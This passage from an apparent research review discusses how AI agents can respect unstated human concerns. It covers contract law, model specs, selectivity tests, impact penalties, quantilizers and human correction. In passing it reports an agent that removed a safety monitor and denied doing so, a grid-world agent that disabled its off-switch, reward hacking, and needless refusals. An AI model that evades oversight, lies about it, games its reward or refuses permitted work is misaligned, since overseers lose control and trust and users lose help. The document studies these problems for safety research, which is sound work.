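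Scale has helped less with pictures. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from images and their captions. People rarely caption a photograph "a cat to the left of a dog". The researchers estimated that only 0.1% of captions in one dataset of about two billion used spatial language of this kind that accurately described the picture. Larger models and more captions did not teach spatial reasoning by default, but explicitly asking annotators for the missing information helped.

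Kamath and colleagues suggest that colour is easier because black looks much the same on a shoe and on a horse, so a model can combine what it learned from separate examples. It can't do this as easily with "before a game" and "before an exam", which look nothing alike. If concerns behave similarly, a model that has read about lost dissertations should have little trouble with lost wedding photographs, because people object to both losses for much the same reasons. It may do worse with a background condition unlike anything people have complained of losing.

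People who learn from words alone have a similar limitation, because even a more capable reader can't recover something that writers left no trace of. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research in which blind people's beliefs about animals' colours matched the inadequate information in what sighted people say.

### How contract law fills gaps

Courts have long had to decide what people meant by agreements that left things out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that developers face the same problem when they write objectives for AI systems. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every situation, but nobody can foresee all of these, and writing them down would cost too much. For example, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday may not mention what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

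Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot with a human worker, each rewarded only for moving boxes across a room. The robot ignores a vase in its path, but the worker walks around it because her contract includes implied terms as well as written ones.

English judges have a well-known test for such terms. In *Shirlaw v Southern Foundries* (1939), Lord Justice MacKinnon imagined an officious bystander interrupting the negotiations to suggest an extra clause. If both parties would have testily answered "Oh, of course!", the clause was already part of their bargain. In the laptop example, the bystander might ask whether the agent must spare a half-written thesis that has no backup.

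This test suits unstated constraints. It also covers concerns that people recognise only when someone names them, because the bystander names them. But judges apply it strictly. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court refused to imply a term refunding rent that Marks & Spencer had paid in advance for a period after its lease ended. A refund might have been fair, but that wasn't enough, because the term had to be obvious or necessary for the contract to work. By that standard, "Shew the children a game" would imply a ban on gambling with dice, but probably not a ban on poker for matchsticks.

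Judges also hear about the vase after it has broken, so they know which question the bystander should have asked. An agent has to think of the question before it acts, and wide reading helps most with this.

A different doctrine, frustration, applies when an event that the contract didn't provide for makes performance impossible or radically different from what the parties agreed. In *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), a music hall burned down before the concerts the organisers had hired it for, and the court excused both sides. In *Krell v Henry* (1903), a man had hired rooms overlooking the route of Edward VII's coronation procession. The written agreement didn't mention the procession, but the court held that he didn't have to pay the balance after the king fell ill and the procession didn't take place.

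The hall and the procession were background conditions of those agreements, so the legal doctrine of frustration offers a model for an agent whose instructions depended on something that has since disappeared. For example, once a company has cancelled its nightly backups, its old instruction to clear disks is no longer a good guide to what it wants.

The doctrine is less helpful when the agent itself destroys the condition, since a party generally can't rely on frustration that it caused. A traffic system that tracks everyone, for example, ends anonymity through its own actions. To protect anonymity, a court would need something like an implied term, and residents might give the bystander different answers. The doctrine also fits gradual losses poorly. In *Davis Contractors v Fareham* (1956), a builder needed 22 months for a job planned for eight, and the House of Lords held that the contract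 still stood because the work had become more expensive but not fundamentally different. Someone could similarly argue that no single new streetlight makes a village fundamentally different.

When an option is unprecedented, neither doctrine finds an existing intention. Lord Radcliffe remarked in the Davis case that parties could hardly have provided, even by implication, for something they neither expected nor foresaw. He thought the court was really speaking for a fair and reasonable person. Its ruling is therefore a new decision, much like a parent's ruling on poker.

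Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need AI systems to draw on norms from outside their written objectives. They don't propose programming in a fixed set of norms, because the right answer depends on the situation. If the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, breaking the vase may be fine, unless the patients consider it sacred. A language model has read a great deal about medical emergencies and sacred objects, but that reading doesn't necessarily give it a reason to act on what it knows. The worker has such reasons, since she might have to pay for the vase, lose future work or feel guilty.

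### How developers rely on this knowledge

AI companies now count on models to infer what users leave unsaid. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to attend to "background desiderata", unstated standards that users might not mention even if asked about their final goals. For example, a person who wants a program fixed probably doesn't want Claude to rewrite it in another programming language. Since asking users directly would miss some of these standards, Claude needs another way to identify them. Askell and colleagues expect it to reason with human concepts by default, because it learned from human text.

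Anthropic generally prefers judgment to rules in guiding Claude, partly because a rule can teach the wrong lesson. If Claude learned to always recommend professional help when someone raised an emotional topic, even when this wasn't in the person's interest, it might also learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping others.

Anthropic also has Claude use the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses, so what Claude knows from reading can become part of the training signal. A Claude model acting as judge can mark down a response that loses someone's thesis, even if no human rater has ever considered such a loss. But if both responses leave the thesis alone, the ranking provides no information about it, whether the judge is an AI or a human.

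OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, already included the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI announced a revision under which models should use good judgment in situations that instructions don't explicitly address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version adds guidance on learning from context and following social norms, and expands the existing requirements on side effects.

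OpenAI's revision also rejects both purely literal obedience and a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, in a passage Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's second thoughts as the user's decision. Mowshowitz regrets that users can now override the rule on controlling side effects, though this may make little practical difference. Letting users override it seems reasonable for the laptop owner's own files, but less so for a colleague's folder on the shared drive.

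### Knowing and caring

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described. An older dispute is partly about whether such failures come from ignorance or something else.

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes literally. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far away from it, and the device blows up the building, throwing her far away. To make the wish safe, the person would have to specify nearly everything they value.

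The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4 had largely overcome this difficulty. Anyone could describe the explosion to GPT-4 and learn that it wasn't what the person wanted. Developers had something close to a function that judges a described outcome about as well as an ordinary person would. Barnett thought that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had treated finding such a function as a major part of the problem, and should now be more optimistic. He wasn't claiming that they had expected AI to misunderstand people, or that alignment was solved.

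Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that a capable system could predict what people want, and that Barnett had missed a step in the argument. The complexity of human wishes mattered because developers have to get something equally complex into the system's preferences. His colleague Rob Bensinger had made the same point in the title of a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, But Doesn't Care*.

By 2026 some people were making a broader version of Barnett's case. They argued that developers can now convey values to a machine by describing them in ordinary language and training on the description, and that much of the earlier literature had assumed this was impossible. They called the problem tractable rather than solved, because trained values can still fail under deliberate tricks or in unfamiliar situations.

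This seems right about what has changed. Before language models, nobody could usefully describe everything a laptop owner would mind losing. Now a developer can use a model to judge each plan and reward an agent for plans the model rates as acceptable, which turns the model's knowledge into a training objective. But the model's judgment is then a proxy, and an agent that searches widely enough may find plans that the model wrongly rates as acceptable. Yudkowsky's distinction still holds, though experiments can now partly answer the question it raises.

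### Evidence that could settle it

In February 2026, social media users shared a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Four leading chat assistants all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Their training data surely included enough to learn that a car has to be present to be washed, but this didn't determine their answers.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that even the right answer is weak evidence, because a model might say "drive" out of habit. They therefore wrote 100 scenarios in two versions that differed by a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, which removed the hidden constraint and reversed the choice people preferred. If p_A is how often a model makes the choice the constraint requires when the constraint applies, and p_R is how often it makes that choice when the constraint doesn't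 apply, its selectivity is

S = p_A − p_R.

A model that always takes the cautious option has a perfect p_A and a selectivity of 0.

| | Constraint applies (p_A) | Constraint removed (p_R) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

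Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters, although the raters' score is inflated because the researchers also used their answers to decide which scenarios to keep. In a separate test of seven open models, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The need to bring the car should have made the distance irrelevant, but the models treated that need as one influence among several. It shifted every model towards driving by a roughly constant amount, and six of the seven still preferred to walk when the car wash was close.

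The same design would work for the laptop. The test would give an agent a folder containing the only copy of a thesis, then an identical folder whose contents are also stored in three other places. An agent that responds to the risk of loss should keep the first folder and be willing to delete the second. An agent that keeps both may only have learned to avoid deleting folders named "thesis".

This still wouldn't distinguish an agent that overlooks a concern from one that notices it and violates it anyway. A developer could have the agent state, just before acting, what the user would mind. If violations then nearly disappear, the agent was mostly failing to notice, which supports Barnett's optimism. In the household tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5.5's plans needed almost no corrections once the researchers told it the preference, but the tests gave it no incentive to ignore that preference.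 A harder test would increase the reward for a violation and vary whether the agent believes anyone will check. If the agent correctly states the concern but violates it more often when the reward is high and nobody seems to be watching, Yudkowsky's distinction matters more.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions a troubling report from OpenAI that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Unless the denial was a mistake, it suggests the agent could predict an objection and acted anyway. A single incident can't show how common this is.

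Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about systems far more capable than today's models, so even excellent results from current models wouldn't refute it. Anthropic warns that its methods could work now and fail as models become more capable. Yudkowsky's view would become less plausible if selectivity and restraint under temptation kept improving with each generation of models, and Barnett's would become less plausible if they got worse.

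### Options nobody has tried

Options that have never existed are the hardest test of what models know, because nobody has written about them from experience. If asked about a pill that replaced sleep, a model could draw on the complaints of insomniacs, but those describe needing sleep and not getting it. It could also draw on Nancy Kress's novel *Beggars in Spain* (1993), in which engineered people who never need to sleep face the resentment of everyone else. Novels need conflict, so they would probably exaggerate the pill's problems, while advertisers would exaggerate its benefits. Gordon and Van Durme expected reporting bias to differ between kinds of writing, and for this pill there are no accounts from users to check either kind against.

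A model asked about the pill will still give a fluent answer. It may predict quite well what people would say in a survey today, but that could be very different from what they would say after a year without sleep. If people would form a preference only when asked, writers have had no preference to record. A developer can look for signs of this by asking the model the same question in several ways, such as what people would pay for the pill and then whether they would choose to take it. Answers that change with the wording suggest that people have no settled preference, although consistent answers may only mean that the same speculation appeared many times in the training data.

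Researchers could test such predictions on the past by training a model only on text from before 2007, describing a smartphone to it, and asking what people would come to miss. Its answer would probably include privacy, which people had discussed for decades, but might omit having nothing to do at a bus stop. Comparing the answer with later complaints would roughly measure how well earlier text can be used to predict what people lose when they gain new options, but would leave out any loss that people still haven't noticed.

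Mathematics is an encouraging example. Long before AI systems produced proofs by the hundred, William Thurston, another Fields medallist, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the work of mathematicians is to advance human understanding. A model trained on text from the 1990s could have learned that many mathematicians would not be satisfied with solutions alone. But Thurston was writing partly from experience of the controversy that began in 1976, when two mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. He thought it reflected a wish to understand the proof as well as to know that the theorem was true. For the pill, the closest thing to such experience comes from the few people who naturally need only four to six hours of sleep, and they still sleep every night.

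## Acting when some concerns may be missing

Even after observing people, questioning them and consulting a language model, a developer may not know whether the resulting list of concerns is complete, but the agent still has to act. Economists have studied a similar decision since *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which analyzes when to develop land if the environmental loss would be permanent and its cost is still uncertain.

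### What waiting is worth

Suppose an agent is planning a floodlit freight depot beside a village with dark nights. The depot would benefit the village by 10 points, but it would permanently end the darkness, which has a 0.3 chance of later proving to be worth 30 points to the villagers.

If the agent builds now, the average result is 10 − 0.3 × 30 = 1. If it first learns whether the darkness matters, then builds only if it doesn't, the average is 0.7 × 10 = 7, before subtracting any loss from the delay. The difference of 6 points is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Delaying can be worthwhile even if the agent doesn't dislike risk, since both figures are plain averages.

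The calculation requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, but with unspoken concerns the chance to learn is often missing. Villagers who have always had dark nights may go another ten years without mentioning them. Let q be the chance that waiting reveals the concern, if it exists. If waiting reveals nothing, the agent builds, so the average result of waiting is 1 + 6q. That is 7 if the concern is certain to be revealed and 1.6 if the chance is one in ten. If q is zero, waiting is worth no more than building at once.

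The agent therefore has to do something during the delay, such as showing villagers a simulated view of the night sky or running a trial. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, notes that some standard conclusions change when development can be partial. Suppose the agent builds a tenth of the depot and finishes it only if nobody minds. The average result is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (1 − 3) = 6.4, nearly as good as learning for free. This assumes that gains and losses shrink in proportion to the depot, but the first few floodlights could do most of the damage to the darkness.

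### When the concern has no probability

In this calculation, somebody had already thought to include a 0.3 chance that darkness matters. If that chance is p, and p is below one third, learning first is worth 20p points more than building now. That is 6 points when p is 0.3 and 0.2 points when p is 0.01. If the agent has never considered that darkness might matter, p is 0 and any delay looks like a waste.

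Evidence can't correct this, because under Bayes' rule a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero. If the villagers complain, the agent has to explain the complaint with the hypotheses it has, perhaps that the villagers dislike construction noise or are holding out for compensation. It may respond by ordering quieter machinery. Statisticians call a prior misspecified when it leaves out the truth.

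A misspecified prior also undermines one argument for expecting an uncertain agent to accept correction. An agent that is unsure what its owner wants has a reason to let the owner stop it, because an objection is evidence that the plan is bad. But that reason lasts only while the agent expects to learn something. If asking loses the agent planning the depot 0.1 points, it stops asking once p falls below 0.005. An agent that has learned everything it thinks it can learn expects to gain nothing by deferring, even if its answer is wrong. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) cites a demonstration by Ryan Carey that one well-known proposal for deferential agents needs to start with the right set of candidate reward functions.

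The developer could reserve some probability, say 5%, for concerns that nobody has thought of. This alone doesn't tell the agent what to do, since an unknown concern might count in favour of the depot as easily as against it. But the agent can give unknown concerns some protection by favouring choices that can be reversed. If the depot would permanently end the village's darkness, waiting a year keeps both options available, because the village could still have a depot next year.

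### Penalising lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned this idea into an impact penalty, which the agent subtracts from its ordinary reward at each step:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the new state departs from a baseline state s′, and β sets how heavily the departure counts. Their measure, relative reachability, is

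d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all |S| possible states.

Suppose a laptop holds three files with no backups, and an agent can keep or delete each one. This gives eight possible states, all of which stay reachable if the agent does nothing. Deleting one file puts the four states that contain it out of reach, for a penalty of 4/8. Deleting all three leaves only one state reachable, for a penalty of 7/8. If the agent can restore a file from a backup, deleting it adds no penalty. An older measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty of 1 whether the agent deletes one file or all three, so after the first deletion the penalty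 no longer discourages further deletions.

The agent doesn't need to know which file is the thesis, but this also means it gets the same penalty for permanently deleting a thesis as for deleting a useless temporary file. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback, but weights learned that way would bring back the gaps in the feedback.

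Turner and colleagues generalised the penalty from states to goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Qᵢ(s, a) is the best total score the agent could expect on extra goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The denominator keeps the size of the penalty comparable across situations, and λ has the same role as β. The formula penalises losses in ability because a robot that smashes expensive factory equipment becomes less able to achieve many goals, probably including one the designers forgot to mention. It also penalises gains, because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

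The researchers tested this in five small grid worlds. An agent could cause harm by pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, blocking a pallet on its way to a person, or rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the conveyor belt that would destroy it. The extra goals assigned random numbers to states, so they contained no information about crates, people or vases. An agent that planned with the penalty achieved the best outcome in all five worlds, and as few as five random goals were enough. An ordinary learning agent achieved it in two worlds, and an earlier version of relative reachability in three.

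The successful agent had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error disabled its off-switch. The first agent's success still supports the central idea that actions which ruin one goal tend to ruin many others, so an agent can protect a goal it was never given.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes rewarding an agent for remaining able to carry out tasks that someone might set later. For example, an agent that deleted a thesis would lose reward because it could no longer print it. The paper leaves open which future tasks to include, and suggests learning them from people. A list based on past requests would include printing a thesis, but probably not walking home unrecognised, because nobody asks an agent to do that.

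None of these methods requires a list of concerns, but, like inverse reward design, they can't protect anything that the agent's inputs don't record. The penalties also measure what the agent can undo, which may differ from what people can undo. For example, an agent that runs a city's cameras could turn them off at any time, so the penalty for installing them might be close to zero, even though residents couldn't turn them off.

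### What to compare the change with

An impact penalty needs a baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues found that the obvious choices can reward strange behaviour.

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a diner couldn't eat it |
| The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent saved a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to break |
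| The world as it would be if the agent did nothing at this step | An agent driving on a bend would crash if it did nothing, so spilling coffee in the car costs it nothing |

The first two happened in experiments, and the third is the researchers' worry about the baseline that worked best. Comparing each step with doing nothing avoided both the sushi and the vase problems. But "doing nothing" has no neutral meaning for an agent already driving a car, running a power grid or looking after a patient. Someone has to decide what safe inaction would be, which draws on the same knowledge of what people care about that the penalty was meant to replace.

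### Trying the idea on language models

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models a text version of the box-pushing world that Krakovna and colleagues had used, with no penalty. The models saw only the grid, their own position and the available moves. Their visible scores averaged between 32 and 42 out of about 45, and a hidden score that also counted irreversible pushes was 6 to 10 points lower. This suggests that general competence doesn't produce a habit of avoiding irreversible actions. It is weak evidence of how the models would treat a real vase, since nothing in a bare grid suggests that anyone minds where a box ends up.

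*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) tested a penalty modelled on attainable utility preservation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played text adventures that offer about five actions at each step, some of which involve stealing, betrayal or other wrongs. Five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each scored every action for a different quality, such as honesty or fairness. The penalty for an action was the total difference between its scores and those of the least harmful action available.

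The system set the strength of the penalty, λ, as it went along:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α).

ℓₜ is the loss at step t, α is the rate of violations the designer will tolerate, and η is the size of each adjustment. With η and α both at 0.1, one violation raises λ by 0.09 and each step without a violation lowers it by 0.01. The results for one game, averaged over ten runs, were:

| Setting | Avoidable violations | Game reward |
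|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the least harmful action | 0% | 35.0 |

A moderate penalty therefore removed many of the violations with no apparent loss of reward, while a strict one reduced the agent's reward by more than a quarter. But the test protected only listed concerns. The researchers used five named qualities instead of random goals, and the game came with a list of 13 kinds of violation. If the agent harms something unlisted, the formula counts the step as safe and lowers λ, which makes the agent less cautious. Overman and Bayati also say that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run rate, and that it assumes the baseline action is safe.

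### Settling for a good action

Another approach leaves the objective alone and limits how hard the agent searches for the best action. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers, which the researcher Jessica Taylor introduced in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ, such as what a person or the original language model would ordinarily do. It ranks the possible actions by their proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q. An action in that top fraction has the probability

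π(a) = γ(a) / q,

and all others have a probability of 0. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. It follows that for any harm whatever, including one that nobody has thought of, the expected amount is at most 1/q times what the base distribution would cause.

The agent described earlier drafted a destructive clean-up once in 10,000 attempts, but carried one out 63% of the time when it chose the highest-scoring of 10,000 drafts. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of drafts destroys files 1% of the time, and one that picks from the top 10% does so 0.1% of the time. Picking from the wider range is safer but gives up more of the benefit of searching.

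The guarantee depends on how rarely the base distribution causes harm. If ordinary behaviour destroys files one time in ten, a limit of 100 times that rate would allow it every time. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates the problem with a system that has five possible outputs. Under strong optimisation of one proxy, the true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then fell to 0.40, while a more limited method ended at 0.60. Under a second proxy, the highest-scoring output was a bad one that the system could already easily produce, and even mild selection lowered the true reward from the start.

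Developers have tested a related method, soft selection, in which the system picks among several high-scoring candidates instead of always taking the top one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that it reduced over-optimisation in a mathematical example. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried it on models that control robots. Without any selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better soft settings raised this by about 8 or 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of that gain. No single setting was best for both completing tasks and avoiding violations under every kind of scoring error. The paper calls the improvement modest.

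### Correcting the proxy along the way

Turner and colleagues describe writing an objective as a repeated game. The designers give the agent a reward function, watch what it does, correct the function and let the agent continue. An impact penalty is useful in this game because a correction comes too late if the agent has already destroyed what the corrected objective would protect.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out when repeated correction is enough. In their model, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and can keep the agent's proxy objective, replace it or switch the agent off. In the worst case these checks don't help, because the agent might destroy a huge amount of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in something it includes. The only safe choice is then to switch the agent off immediately.

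The outlook improves if the agent wastes no resources and reduces one attribute only to free resources for another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that in that case, true utility rises along with the proxy, at least for a while, if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those where a little more of the shared resource would add the most true utility. A person can keep true utility rising by repeatedly updating the proxy, provided the agent doesn't change the world faster than the person can respond.

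On the recommendation platform that started at (3, 3, 6, 6), a little extra capacity could at first raise revenue or quality twice as much as diversity or well-being. The designers' proxy of revenue and quality was therefore the right one at the start. It stopped being right at (5, 5, 5, 5), where extra capacity could raise any of the four attributes by the same amount. Someone who noticed this and switched the agent off would have kept true utility at 20 instead of letting it fall to 14.1.

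Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything they care about. To rank attributes by sensitivity, a designer would have to measure each attribute and true utility. Using several proxies can help, but all of them may omit the same thing. The objection is especially strong for tacit concerns, because a designer can't rank an attribute that nobody has thought of.

Neth's alternative, which he calls "chill optimization", requires much less. People build the best proxy they can and let the agent pursue it. They need to know only whether life is getting better or worse overall. If it gets worse, they stop the agent, try to build a better proxy and start again. The designers of the platform could have used this method without measuring diversity, as long as they noticed that users were becoming less happy.

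Neth acknowledges that this approach has limits. Things might get worse immediately, the effects might take years to appear, and a decline might have another cause, such as a natural disaster. The approach also requires the agent to let people switch it off. Stopping works best for losses that build up gradually, and does nothing for a thesis that disappears in a single step. An impact penalty suits the thesis better. But the penalty may not apply to a slow change that the agent could easily reverse, even if that change shows up as growing discontent.

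Correction also works better if the agent raises doubts before anyone notices a problem. Current training doesn't reliably teach this. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that when it was unclear which contact a user meant, none of the trained versions learned to ask. The paper cites earlier work that traces such guessing to pretraining, where a model learns to fill in whatever is missing.

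### What caution costs

All of these methods can make an agent less useful. In the grid worlds, an agent with λ above 1 never reached its goal, because the penalty for finishing the task outweighed the reward. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether 17 models could tell when not to act, and also counted needless refusals against them. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%. Models that were better at completing tasks weren't generally better at holding back, so developers probably can't rely on greater capability to balance the two.

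Delay can do permanent damage too. A hospital that postpones a better system for finding urgent cases can adopt it next year, but some patients will have died by then. In the depot example, waiting is better only if it loses less than 6 points. The calculation has to include irreversible losses from both acting and waiting.

The most serious objection is that caution favours the status quo, including its injustices. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an agent that leaves everything outside its proxy unchanged. With a suitable proxy, every gain for the agent is a real gain for people. On the platform that started at (3, 3, 6, 6), true utility would rise from 18 to about 19.5 and stay there. On the platform that started at (2, 2, 2, 2), it would rise from 8 to about 17.6, but diversity and well-being would each remain at 2, compared with 5 in the best possible state, so anyone who depended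 mainly on those two would be no better off.

The same thing could happen to families whom a city's old housing rules have kept out of its better neighbourhoods. An agent that takes the present allocation of homes as its baseline is penalized for changing it but not for leaving it alone. This caution is easiest to defend when the present is already fairly good, which is roughly what Neth's Actual Balance condition requires, but the excluded families have no reason to agree that it is.

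Defenders of caution reply that an impact penalty discourages high-impact actions without forbidding them, so a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Krakovna and colleagues give the example that an omelette is worth breaking eggs for, but a slightly shorter route isn't worth breaking a vase. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a heavy penalty and lowering it until the agent becomes useful, which at least keeps early mistakes mild.

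A developer can also apply the caution only to the agent's own initiatives, not to changes that people have chosen. If the city council hears from tenants and votes to change the housing rules, the agent can carry out the decision however much it alters the present allocation. This seems the best answer to the charge of protecting injustice, because it limits the agent's decisions without limiting people's. But the excluded families may have little influence over the council, and an agent that defers to the council will then preserve their exclusion just as much as one that penalises change.
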